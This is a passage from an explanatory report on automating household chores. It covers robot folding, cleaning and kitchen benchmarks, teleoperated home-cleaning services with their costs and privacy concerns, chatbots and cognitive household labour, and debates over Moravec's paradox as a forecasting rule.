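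A household robot also needs transfer, the ability to do a learned task with new objects or in a new home without retraining. Rivière and Denain consider this the main bottleneck, because a factory can arrange its surroundings around a robot, but a family will not retrain one whenever it buys new pans. Physical Intelligence had the strongest evidence of transfer. Its π0.6 model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and π0.5, trained on data from around 104 homes, tidied bedrooms it had never encountered. Dyna's robot had folded in an office lobby, a parking lot and an exhibition hall.

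Kitchens were harder because no single robot could do the whole job. The American company Figure had shown its $130,000 humanoid robot loading and unloading a dishwasher, adding detergent and starting the cycle. The robot did not handle forks or knives, and Figure had not shown it doing this in other kitchens. Physical Intelligence's robots wiped surfaces and put utensils away in unfamiliar homes. Nobody had tested robots on a nearly full dishwasher or dried-on food. No robot had lifted a trash bag out of an indoor bin or closed the bag. Tesla's Optimus had only picked up a bag and dropped it into an outdoor bin in a training warehouse. Loki Robotics' wheeled robot took bags out of office buildings by elevator, but it had one arm and could not tie a bag.

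Cooking was the chore furthest from automation. No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad, and in the best demonstrations a person had already peeled and cut the ingredients. Rivière and Denain also set a harder test for cooking than for the other chores, requiring a robot to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations. A robot that could make only three dinners would fail their test but might still satisfy some families.

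### Results since February

π0.7 improved on transfer. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the single general model matches the company's earlier specialist models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. The company also tried it on a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no laundry recordings at all. The arms folded T-shirts as often as experienced human operators did when they used them for that job for the first time. The operators had an average of 375 hours of practice at teleoperation, so the comparison is a demanding one, although they were new to folding with those arms.

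The robot still struggled with unfamiliar kitchen equipment. When researchers told it to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, it made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when someone talked it through the steps. After several rounds of this coaching, the researchers trained the model that gives the robot instructions to supply the steps itself. In principle, an owner could teach a robot to use a new appliance by talking to it, without special equipment. In October 2026 the company began to open its latest models to outside developers.

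The remote workers at Weave's laundromat had less to do as well. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that the folding robot ran without human help 92 percent of the time. That leaves about 38 minutes of remote control in an eight-hour shift.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge allows a rough comparison between years. Teams control a robot in simulated houses through complete chores, from switching on a radio to cooking a meal, and a chore counts as a full success only if every goal is met. The *Challenge Leaderboard* for 2025 shows that the winning team finished 12.4 percent of the tasks in the final test. This is probably the origin of the 88 percent failure rate that *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) quotes from Stanford's AI Index. That figure was out of date by November, when the second-placed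 team in the 2026 contest finished 41.2 percent, as *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports. The 2026 contest had twice as many tasks and allowed one and a half times as long as a person took, instead of twice as long.

These scores overstate the robots' abilities in one respect, because every team had 200 recordings of each task in the test. A home would also contain children, pets and breakable things that a simulator leaves out. Success rates for real robot arms are lower than the best laundry figures but are improving quickly. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, robots attempted 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, 20 times each, and succeeded 57.9 percent of the time, compared with 26.7 percent for π0.5.

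The same researchers tested how well a robot recovers from a mistake, which may matter more than its first-try success. While making coffee, the robot sometimes failed to place the paper filter. Plain retries worked 14 times out of 100, but with an added component that used the history of the failed attempt, the robot succeeded 94 times out of 100. If each step succeeds with probability p and one retry succeeds with probability r, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability

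P = [p + (1 − p)r]^n

A robot that completes each step of a 20-step chore 95 percent of the time has only a 36 percent chance of finishing the chore without retries. Allowing one retry per step raises this to about 42 percent when r, the chance that a retry succeeds, is 0.14, and to about 94 percent when r is 0.94. The calculation assumes that a failure does no lasting damage, as when a filter goes in crooked, so it overstates the chance of success for chores where a robot might drop a plate.

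General-purpose language models have also begun to control robots directly. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, take over 14 tasks on which their own trained model was weak. On average it met 64 percent of each task's goals, compared with 11 percent for the trained model. They cite a team that used GPT-6 Astra for all 100 tasks and finished 37 percent of them, using an average of more than 70 million tokens and 400 minutes per task. The human demonstrations lasted under six minutes. In tests by the AI company Anthropic, language models that supervised a trained robot model made it slightly worse overall, but the strongest ones helped on tasks that it could not do alone.

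The robots' performance on this benchmark roughly tripled in a year, but it is still well short of what a family would need, because the owner of a robot that completes two chores in five would have to check all five.

### Robots for hire

Tau Robotics, a start-up in San Francisco, began sending humanoid robots to customers' homes in late July 2026. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that each robot costs $50,000 to make and that Tau opened the pilot to 1,000 households by invitation. Customers pay $30 per robot for a one-hour session. In September, Min's *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* reported that Tau had cleaned more than 50 homes in about a month and had started a waiting list. In early December the service was still open only to selected applicants and usually sent two robots to each home, according to Maxam's *San Francisco residents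 can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (2026).

The robots vacuum, wipe counters, clear clutter, take out the trash, and move chairs and small tables out of the way. They cannot climb stairs. An operator in virtual-reality goggles watches through each robot's cameras and controls it. Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, told KTVU that a person and an AI control the robot jointly (*Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*), and told CBS News that humans mostly decide where the robot vacuums. He did not give a percentage for the AI's share. Tau admits that the robots are slower and less capable than a human cleaner.

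Tau also collects training data in its customers' homes. If two robots visited each of the first 50 homes once, Tau collected about 100 hours of recordings, compared with the 1,950 hours that BEHAVIOR gave its contestants. Koch aims for 1,000 cleanings a week in 2027, which would produce 2,000 hours of recordings a week with two robots per visit. But Tau had only eight robots in August, and it used most of them for development.

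X Square, a robot company in Shenzhen, began a different service earlier in the year. According to Shenzhen Daily's *China's first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* (2026), a professional cleaner and a robot visit the home together and share the work. The robot picks up toys and shoes, wipes surfaces, cleans the cat litter box and changes the bin liners. The cleaner talks to the client and does the disinfecting, and the cleaner and robot fold the duvet together. A three-hour session costs 74 yuan, or about $10.70, and customers in March had to wait weeks for a slot.

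That is about half the price of a cleaner who comes alone, even though the customer gets both a cleaner and a robot. Unless the robot lets the cleaner fit in many more homes a day, X Square is probably selling at a loss to win customers and collect data. The service's popularity therefore shows that people will let a robot into their homes when cleaning is half price, but it is weak evidence of what they would pay for the robot's work alone.

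In Wuhan, Hubei Giga World Robot planned to lend 100 of its SeeLight S1 humanoids to ordinary families for free from the third quarter of 2026. China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reports that more than 2,000 people had written to the company before it published the terms, including a couple aged 75 who struggled with cooking and cleaning. In the company's own survey, people considered 50,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $7,400 to $14,800, an acceptable price. The company's promotional video shows the robot cooking eggs, loading the washing machine, and hanging up and folding the clothes. A trial in 100 homes would be much better evidence than the video, which doesn't show how often the robot fails or how many takes it needed.

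### 1X's NEO

The best-known robot for private buyers is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It is 168 centimetres tall, has a soft body and runs for about four hours on a charge. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month minimum. 1X began taking orders in October 2025 and promised deliveries in 2026.

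Few buyers, if any, probably had a NEO by early December 2026. In July, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected the robot to reach American homes at the end of the year for buyers who put down a $200 deposit. Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, still described it as available for pre-order on 9 October. Two weeks later, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) announced that humanoids had finally come to apartments, but the NEO it described was on sale and controlled by an operator in a headset.

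Remote human operators do most of NEO's difficult work. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried the robot in 2025, operators controlled it for every task. A customer who wants a complicated chore done, such as cleaning the bathroom, has to let a 1X employee take control of the robot's body and cameras. 1X has since improved the hardware. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes new hands with touch sensors and grip-force control, which should help with glassware, but adds that the robot still lacks the reliable autonomy needed for everyday chores.

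Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, argued that 1X should accept this and sell remote housekeeping as a service. Remote workers could clean homes, hotels and care facilities through the robots, and the company would earn money from the start while collecting the recordings it needs for autonomy. Tau launched a similar business eight months after Crowe published the proposal.

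Few humanoid robots of any kind are in homes. The British bank Barclays estimates that companies deployed about 15,000 humanoids in 2025, 90 percent of them in industrial settings such as factories and warehouses. That leaves about 1,500 for all other uses. In the same period, manufacturers were selling more than 20 million robot vacuums and similar machines a year.

### Privacy and safety

A teleoperated robot lets a stranger see inside the home and records what the stranger sees. Tau's robots film continuously from the head and both wrists, and customers cannot opt out. Tau says on its website, which KTVU quotes, that the video is "not a byproduct of the cleaning. It is the training data". The footage includes unblurred faces, and Tau's operators, supervisors, engineers and contractors may have access to it. Tau keeps it indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion. Even then, Tau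 cannot remove what a model has already learned from it.

Tau has switched off its robots' microphones, promises not to run facial recognition or sell personal information, and lets customers mark rooms and objects as off-limits. The robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in. This protects privacy but excludes some of the chores that people most want to hand over, such as cleaning the toilet, which one customer told Min she did not want to do.

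Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, points out that the cameras may also record bills and receipts left lying around. A human cleaner might notice them too, but wouldn't store a copy. But Crowe also cites Kyle Vogt, the founder of another home-robot company, who expects people to accept the loss of privacy as they did with Airbnb and Uber. The comparison is weak because neither service films the inside of its customers' homes. Still, Tau's waiting list suggests that some people don't mind the filming.

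The robots can also hurt people. Goldberg told CBS News that humanoids are heavier than they look, may fall over, and may thrash as they try to get up. They can pinch someone who tries to lift them. He would not want one near a small child, which would rule out many of the homes with the most housework. NEO weighs about 30 kilograms and has a soft covering, which should reduce the danger, but it also sometimes falls.

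Tau relies on its operators to prevent accidents. They watch for people who come too close and can put the robot into a safety mode, in which it lies down on the floor. This makes operators harder to replace than the folding results suggest. A robot that works alone 92 percent of the time in a laundromat needs help when it drops a shirt, but one working alone in a family kitchen has to recognise a running toddler every time. No household result from 2026 measures whether robots can do this.

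### What an hour of saved work costs

The price of a robot's hour says little until we know how much it gets done. If a robot costs p dollars an hour and takes s times as long as a person, replacing one hour of human work costs

c = p × s

Rivière and Denain found that household robots were two to ten times slower than people. At Tau's price of $30 an hour, work that takes a person an hour would cost between $60 and $300. This range comes from robots that worked alone, and a robot controlled by a skilled operator may be faster or slower. Rivière and Denain put the average price of a professional cleaner's visit in the United States at $175, or about $58 an hour if a visit takes three hours. At that rate, Tau's robots would have to work at least half as fast as a person to compete.

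Rivière and Denain argue that speed matters less at home than these figures suggest, because a robot can work while the family is out. This holds only if the robot works without an operator. When a person controls the robot throughout, a robot that takes three times as long as the customer would uses three hours of the operator's time to save the customer one, so total human work rises. This arrangement makes economic sense only if the operator earns much less than the customer's time is worth, or if the recordings are valuable enough to cover the loss.

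A slightly longer formula shows what autonomy would change. Let k be the cost of the robot per working hour, w the operator's hourly wage and a the share of the time that the robot works alone:

c = s × [k + (1 − a)w]

Suppose a $50,000 robot lasts 10,000 working hours, so k is $5, and an operator costs $20 an hour. The table gives the cost of replacing one hour of human work, leaving out transport, repairs and the company's other expenses.

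| Robot's speed | Operator always in control | Robot alone half the time | Robot alone 92% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times slower | $50 | $30 | $13 |
| 5 times slower | $125 | $75 | $33 |
| 10 times slower | $250 | $150 | $66 |

At 92 percent autonomy, one operator could in theory look after 12 robots, but in practice several would sometimes need help at once, so the savings would be smaller. A company might accept losses now because, in the table, moving from full teleoperation to 92 percent autonomy cuts the cost by almost three-quarters, even if the robot gets no faster.

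NEO's subscription looks cheaper. At $499 a month, it would cost about $16 for each hour saved if the robot saved its owner an hour a day. Buying the robot for $20,000 costs as much as 40 months of the subscription. In the American diaries for 2025, a man and a woman together spent about 77 minutes a day on indoor cleaning, laundry and washing up, so NEO would have to take over more than three-quarters of those chores to save an hour. If it took over a third, the cost would rise to about $38 an hour, not counting the time its owner spends supervising it, booking operators and tidying up after mistakes.

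The subscription can't pay for much teleoperation either. If a NEO worked entirely by remote control at half a person's speed, doing an hour's worth of chores a day would take about 61 hours of an operator's time a month. Spending the whole $499 on the operator would pay about $8 an hour and leave nothing for the robot. 1X can offer this price only if its operators step in rarely, if customers use the robot for just a few hours a month, or if it expects to lose money on early subscribers in exchange for data from their homes.

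## 2022 to 2026: AI assistants take on household planning and paperwork

Chatbots can help with unpaid household work that isn't physical, such as noticing that the children have outgrown their coats, finding out when the library books are due and filling in school forms. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have adopted chatbots at home much faster than they adopted any household appliance. It is less clear how much time this has saved them.

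### The planning side of running a home

Sociologists call this work cognitive household labour. The standard account is Daminger's *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor* (2019), based on interviews with both members of 35 married couples, all college-educated parents of young children. Each person logged every decision they made outside their job over 24 hours. Daminger found four activities: anticipating a need, identifying options for meeting it, deciding among them, and monitoring the result.

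*How Couples Share "Cognitive Labor" and Why it Matters*, Daminger's summary of her research for Behavioral Scientist, gives the example of a mother whose toddler was waking earlier every morning. She foresaw that she would soon get very little sleep (anticipating). She asked other parents for advice and compared clocks that turn green when a child may get up (identifying). She bought one (deciding) and watched whether her son stayed in bed (monitoring).

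Women did more of this work in 26 of the 32 different-sex couples. They mostly took the lead in anticipating and monitoring, while couples more often shared the search for options and usually decided together. When couples chose a daycare centre, the woman nearly always started the search and drew up the shortlist. Couples can put off a decision until a convenient evening, but a parent may realise during a work meeting that the children need winter boots. The sample was small and well-off, but Daminger later interviewed 136 people across the socioeconomic spectrum and found a similar imbalance in every class group.

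Time diaries record only main activities, so they miss most of this work, which people often do while driving or cooking.

### What people ask chatbots

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes an analysis of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming. Practical guidance made up 28.3 percent of messages, including the 10.2 percent that were for tutoring and teaching. Requests for information, including questions about products and recipes, made up another 21.3 percent. According to a newer OpenAI report, 69 percent of messages in the consumer version are unrelated to work.

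Most of these messages are probably not about unpaid household work either. A student who asks a chatbot to explain algebra is not doing home production under Reid's test, because nobody can learn algebra on the student's behalf. But if a parent would otherwise have explained it, the chatbot has saved the parent some work. OpenAI's categories do not separate the two cases.

*AI is changing motherhood for the worse* (McCloskey, 2026) reports that 81 percent of parents use AI for parenting support. According to The Straits Times' *Can AI apps be a mum's second brain?* (2026), families use general chatbots and specialised apps such as Ollie and Fambot for school schedules, bills and childcare paperwork, and two in three parents in one survey felt that AI had reduced their mental load. One Ollie user, a medical resident in Kansas City, had a five-year-old who could not borrow a library book because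 the last one was still at home. The family had not realised that the due date changed from week to week. Anticipating such problems is the part of household work that falls mostly on women.

A feeling of relief is weak evidence of hours saved, because people are poor at estimating how much time they spend on housework. But less worry is a benefit even if it saves no time.

### Why chatbots spread faster than appliances

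Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed Americans in August and November 2024 and found that 33.7 percent had used generative AI outside work, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. By comparison, the share of American homes with a vacuum cleaner took most of the 1920s to rise from 9 to 28 percent.

The same kind of S-shaped curve used earlier for appliances can also be fitted to ChatGPT use. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, tracked browsing on home computers and found that 9.3 percent of households had used ChatGPT by the end of 2023 and 16.3 percent by the end of 2024. With a ceiling of 100 percent, a curve through those two points takes about seven years to go from 10 to 90 percent, compared with about 22 years for refrigerators and about 54 for vacuum cleaners. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on one year of growth. The data also leave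 out phones, so actual use was higher.

Families have taken up AI assistants quickly mainly because a chatbot costs almost nothing to try. Sarah Dooley, who runs a business teaching mothers to use AI, told Axios in *AI moves into family life* (2026) that the barriers for families in cost and technical knowledge are "next to nothing". Developers now market assistants to mothers that are free or much cheaper than hiring a person, according to Axios' *AI is triaging mothers' hidden labor* (2025). A family can start on a phone it already owns and stop at any time, whereas a family that wanted a washing machine in 1920 often had to have the house wired first.

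This comparison favors chatbots in two ways. Chatbots depend on phones and internet connections, which took decades to spread, just as washing machines depended on household wiring. Trying a chatbot once is also a much weaker form of adoption than buying a refrigerator. At the end of 2024, ChatGPT accounted for only 0.4 percent of the time households spent browsing on their home computers.

Take-up also varied by age and income. By late 2024, 24.1 percent of the youngest third of age groups had used ChatGPT at home, compared with 10.6 percent of the oldest, and the gap had grown from 7.8 to 13.5 points in a year. The gap between high and low incomes was smaller, at 7 points. Schubert (2026), in *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, doubts that slower adopters have simply not heard of the technology. Older people, the slowest to adopt, also spend the most time on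 household activities and so had the most time to save.

### What people did with the time

Blank and colleagues also wrote the most direct study of generative AI and time at home. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research brought it to a wide audience in the article *AI's big productivity boost?*, which reported that ChatGPT made people 76 to 176 percent more efficient at productive tasks online and that they spent the time saved on leisure.

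The data come from Comscore, a company that measures web audiences. Households let it record every site they visit on their home computers in return for free software and similar rewards. The researchers had browsing records for more than 200,000 households from 2021 to 2024 and based their main estimates on 42,886 of them. They used a language model to classify 160,000 websites as productive, leisure, mixed-use or advertising networks. Productive sites include search engines, shops, banks, job boards and online courses.

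Comparing ChatGPT users with non-users would mislead. Someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, without one causing the other. Blank and colleagues instead calculated the share of each household's online time in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that went to sites such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet, where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five main activities. They then compared households of similar age and income in the same metropolitan area. Dinkelman used the same strategy with the slope of the land in South Africa. It works here only if browsing habits in 2021 affected later changes in browsing solely by affecting ChatGPT use.

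Households whose share was one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Their leisure browsing also grew about 4 percent more than other households' between 2022 and 2024, while their productive browsing did not change. If the extra ChatGPT users caused all of that 4 percent, they would have had to increase their leisure browsing to about 4.5 times its former level. Search sites' share of users' browsing time fell by 18 percentage points, and games' share rose by 10.

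These estimates are very imprecise. The published statistics imply a 95 percent range of about 1.1 to 18 times for the increase in leisure browsing. For productive browsing, where the estimate is no change, the range is from about a third to nearly three times the former time.

The researchers did not observe how long any task took, so they inferred the gain in efficiency. They used rainfall, which keeps people indoors, to measure how households divide extra time online. When total browsing rose by 1 percent, leisure browsing rose by 1.37 percent and productive browsing by 0.93 percent, a ratio of 0.68. Leisure browsing had grown by 1.51 on a logarithmic scale, so productive browsing should have grown by 0.68 × 1.51, or 1.02. It grew by only 0.01, and Blank and colleagues attribute the gap to faster work:

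(1 − η) × ln(1 + δ) = 0.68 × 1.51 − 0.01 ≈ 1.01

Here δ is the gain in efficiency and η measures how readily a household does more of a task when the task becomes quicker. If η is below 1, the household spends less time on the task.

Blank and colleagues' headline range is a "scaled" gain, calculated from the whole left-hand side of the equation, including the factor (1 − η). Read literally, the range would mean that an hour's task now takes 22 to 34 minutes, but solving for δ itself gives a much larger gain: in every scenario they consider, productive tasks would have to become at least 23 times as fast. A chatbot may manage something like that for a question about a leaking tap, which the researchers suggest used to take 20 to 30 minutes of browsing and now takes under two. Such a speedup isn't believable as an average for all shopping, banking and coursework, which suggests that the estimated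 rise in leisure browsing is much too high.

The extra leisure time also cannot have come from productive browsing, which did not shrink. By the same estimates, total time on the home computer more than tripled, so the added hours must have come from phones, television or offline activities, none of which Comscore recorded. Some people may have moved from one screen to another.

The gains may not have been in unpaid household work. In the half hour around each visit to ChatGPT, people spent unusually long on Google, the course platform Instructure, the design site Canva and the job site Indeed, and unusually little time on Amazon and eBay. That looks more like homework and job hunting than running a home. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that people use chatbots mainly for tasks rather than entertainment, but weak evidence that chatbots have cut the time spent on chores.

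### The checking stays with the same person

Daminger doubts that AI will shrink household planning much. In a newsletter on AI and care, Daminger expects it to do what dishwashers and dryers did, making the work less tedious without taking up much less time. People who hand over a planning task usually take on new ones. They have to explain their preferences, update them, and notice when the assistant has applied a rule that should have had an exception. For a single task the saving is

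time saved = t − (b + c + q × r)

where t is how long the task takes unaided, b the time to brief the assistant, c the time to check its work, q the chance that an error gets through, and r the time needed to put the error right. Suppose a summer-camp form takes 30 minutes by hand, and briefing and checking take five minutes each. If one form in ten goes wrong and costs an hour to fix, the assistant saves 14 minutes, less than half the original time. If the parent gives up checking and errors rise to four in ten, the saving falls to one minute.

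The person who checks the assistant's work is probably the one who already did the monitoring, usually the mother. Daminger compares AI to a spouse who helps when asked but leaves the other spouse to decide what needs doing. Daminger writes that AI could be the best helper ever, but that if it became the manager, the work would lose the attention to family members that makes it a form of care.

That argument is stronger for decisions about a child's welfare than for library books. Assistants that read school emails and send reminders already do a little anticipating. In an earlier article, Daminger recommends timely reminders, from schools or doctors for example, to relieve parents of some of that work. The management researchers Elizabeth Altman and Beth Humberd told UMass Lowell that a mother may gain when others in the family use a chatbot. For example, a father looking for something to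 do with the children can ask ChatGPT instead of calling her at work. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

The sociologist Marianne Cooper (2026) argues in *Can AI Free Women from the Mental Load of Caregiving?* that earlier innovations did not liberate women. Housewives with washing machines washed more clothes, and parents with an AI planner could likewise research every summer camp in the county. The browsing data fit this argument if online tasks got faster while the time spent on them stayed the same, because people must then have been doing more of them. But the data are equally consistent with tasks that got no faster, so they don't show whether she is right. McCloskey worries that a machine with an answer to everything may weaken mothers' trust in their own judgement.

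### How many hours software alone could remove

The table below uses the 2025 diaries to estimate roughly how much household work software could remove without a robot, for a man and a woman with average hours. The shopping figure excludes medical appointments, haircuts and similar services because people have to attend them in person. These take about ten minutes a day, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' detailed categories.

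| Task | Hours a week, man and woman together | Cautious case | Generous case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household management | 2.4 | 40% = 1.0 | 75% = 1.8 |
| Shopping and other services | 8.5 | 0 | 30% = 2.5 |
| Care of people in the household | 6.9 | 0 | 5% = 0.3 |
| Preparing food and drink | 7.7 | 0 | 5% = 0.4 |
| Total | 25.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

In the cautious case, software helps only with household management and saves 40 percent of that time. The figure comes from an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, cited by Blank and colleagues, in which ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by that much. The shares in the generous case are guesses. In that case, an assistant handles most bills and forms, replaces almost a third of shopping time with online orders, helps with homework and plans the meals.

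Software alone could therefore save an average man and woman a combined one to five hours a week, or 2 to 11 percent of the roughly 46 hours they spend on household activities, shopping and care. Two hours seems a reasonable middle guess, because much shopping time is spent walking round shops, and somebody still has to pack and deliver an online order. By comparison, they together spend about nine hours a week on indoor cleaning, laundry and washing up.

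The estimate leaves out planning that people do while doing something else. If an assistant keeps track of the dentist's appointment, a father who used to think about it while driving still drives for just as long, so his time diary would show no hours saved even though he had one less thing to remember.

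## 1988 to 2026: Moravec's paradox as a forecasting rule

Software alone can remove only a few hours of household work a week, because most of the work is handling things. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement was difficult or impossible. Some forecasters use this observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, as a rule and expect AI to take over intellectually demanding work first and manual work that feels easy last. If the rule is reliable, robots will take over housework long after AI has transformed offices and laboratories.

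### Moravec's explanation

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) describes how researchers ran into the problem. By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected their computers to cameras and robot arms. The best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Around 1990 Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec worked, had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but roboticists could build only a complex and unreliable machine to move the pieces.

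Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we are not very good at it. We didn't notice because until recently nothing else could reason better. We also overlook our skill at seeing and moving, because everyone has it.

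By comparing the retina with computer-vision programs that do similar work, Moravec estimated that imitating a retina takes a billion calculations a second and imitating a whole brain takes ten trillion. Computing power had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected hardware to match even the best-developed parts of the brain in less than fifty years. A single AI chip now exceeds ten trillion operations a second, yet robots still do laundry poorly, so a shortage of computing power cannot fully explain why housework has been slow to automate.

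### Erdil's version

Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Epoch AI, 2024) reworks the argument because the age of a skill alone does not explain the pattern. Basic communication is old, for example, but computers exchange information far faster than people do.

The first step is that the genome is too small to specify the strengths of the brain's connections. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing the strength of each in a single byte would take 100 terabytes. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes, though two bits a pair would give 750. Either way, the connections hold more than 100,000 times as much information as the genome. Erdil concludes that evolution could set only the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, leaving each person to learn the rest.

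The second step compares that learning with the training of AI. The brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, and a person lives for about 10^9 seconds by the age of 30. Multiplying the two gives

training effort of a brain ≈ 10^23 to 10^25 operations

Leading AI systems already used at least that much in 2024 and learned from far more data than any person encounters. People were still better at many tasks, so the brain must have better learning methods for them.

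Erdil then argues that the skills evolution would have tuned most must be old, and that doing them better must have helped people survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication fails the second, because a gifted communicator gains little among companions who communicate badly. Reasoning is too new to meet the first.

When evolution has pushed a skill close to its limit in everyone, people differ little in it. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as someone else's for genetic reasons, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. We judge a task's difficulty partly by how far the best people exceed the typical person, so we think chess is hard and walking is easy. Erdil's forecasting rule is that AI should automate a task sooner when this gap is larger among people with equal training. He calls his picture speculative and treats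 the gap as one signal among many.

Two of these steps are open to dispute. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador popularised the argument from the size of the genome but drew a different conclusion from it, namely that the genome stores compressed wiring rules, which produce skills directly. His evidence, in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), is that many animals are competent too early to have learned much. A colt walks within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. A later study, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, applied the idea to artificial networks. It compressed their connections into a much smaller "genome", and the networks rebuilt from it performed well without further training.

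Skills that evolved long ago are hard to reproduce on either account. If evolution mainly improved how the brain learns, engineers who found a similar method could reproduce many physical skills at once, but if it stored the skills themselves, engineers may have to recover them one by one.

The other dispute is about how much people vary in ability. A reader commenting on a copy of Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that physical skill varies enormously, as Olympic gymnasts show, and that walking seems easy only because we have forgotten learning it. Another replied that an ordinary 30-year-old can walk a marathon in about nine hours, 4.5 times the record time, but an ordinary chess player given 4.5 times as long to think would not beat the best. The answer depends on the activity measured, and a forecaster can choose one that suits the forecast.

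### The predicted order, two years later

Erdil expected AI to make early progress in the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. He expected progress to come later for car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons because their work needs dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists usually work in person too, but they don't need much dexterity, so he did not expect their jobs to resist automation for that reason.

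The early part of the list has held up well. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to many optimization problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Art and management are harder to score because neither has an agreed test of success.

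Automation of manual work has lagged, as Erdil expected. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's humanoids completed 56 percent of their trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole task. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, observes that there is still no robot equivalent of ChatGPT that ordinary people can try.

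Erdil deserves only moderate credit for this. Language models were already writing code and solving competition mathematics in December 2024, so a forecaster who extended recent trends would have produced much the same list of what would be automated early. Two years is also too short to test a prediction that plumbers and surgeons will be automated late.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) extends the argument to the whole American labour market. Three AI models scored more than 19,000 job tasks on how much people's performance varies, how much data exists, how much the task depends on knowledge that is hard to put into words, and how far the brain's methods are ahead of AI's. Management, science and engineering ranked as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. This ranking is negatively correlated with the one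 Frey and Osborne produced in 2013, before large language models existed. However, the models that assigned the scores had probably read about Moravec's paradox, and their instructions used software debugging as an example of a task with abundant data, so the ranking is not independent evidence for the theory.

### Narayanan's objections

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, argues that nobody has tested the paradox and that it has no predictive power. A fair test would require sampling from all tasks, measuring how hard each is for people and for AI, and plotting the results. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them. Measuring the brightness of a picture and playing tic-tac-toe are easy for both people and computers, so nobody mentions them. Predicting hit songs or stock prices is hard for both, so few serious researchers try.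 That leaves tasks like playing soccer, which is easy for people and hard for AI, and searching the web, which is hard for people and easy for AI.

Suppose, for example, that 100 tasks are split evenly among four groups: easy for both people and AI, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for AI. Difficulty for people then doesn't predict difficulty for AI. If we drop the 50 tasks in the first two groups, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for AI, and vice versa, although the tasks themselves haven't changed. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, an online essay, makes the same objection and lists protein folding among the problems that are hard for both. AI now predicts the shapes of most proteins well, so tasks also move between groups over time.

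Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary explanation. The programs that Moravec admired worked only in narrow worlds with fixed rules, such as stacking blocks, and failed on messier problems because they lacked common sense. Reasoning may have evolved recently, but it builds on abilities that animal brains developed over hundreds of millions of years. There may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine can learn without them.

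Narayanan's third objection is that relying on the paradox may give people false comfort about robots, because a sudden jump in performance could happen at any time. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until performance at recognizing objects jumped around 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the science behind that jump in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but they needed fast graphics chips to make it work. Narayanan would rather prepare for technologies that are already on the way. Factories took 40 years to replace steam with electric power, and Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, so in both cases there was plenty of time to react.

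### Testing the paradox

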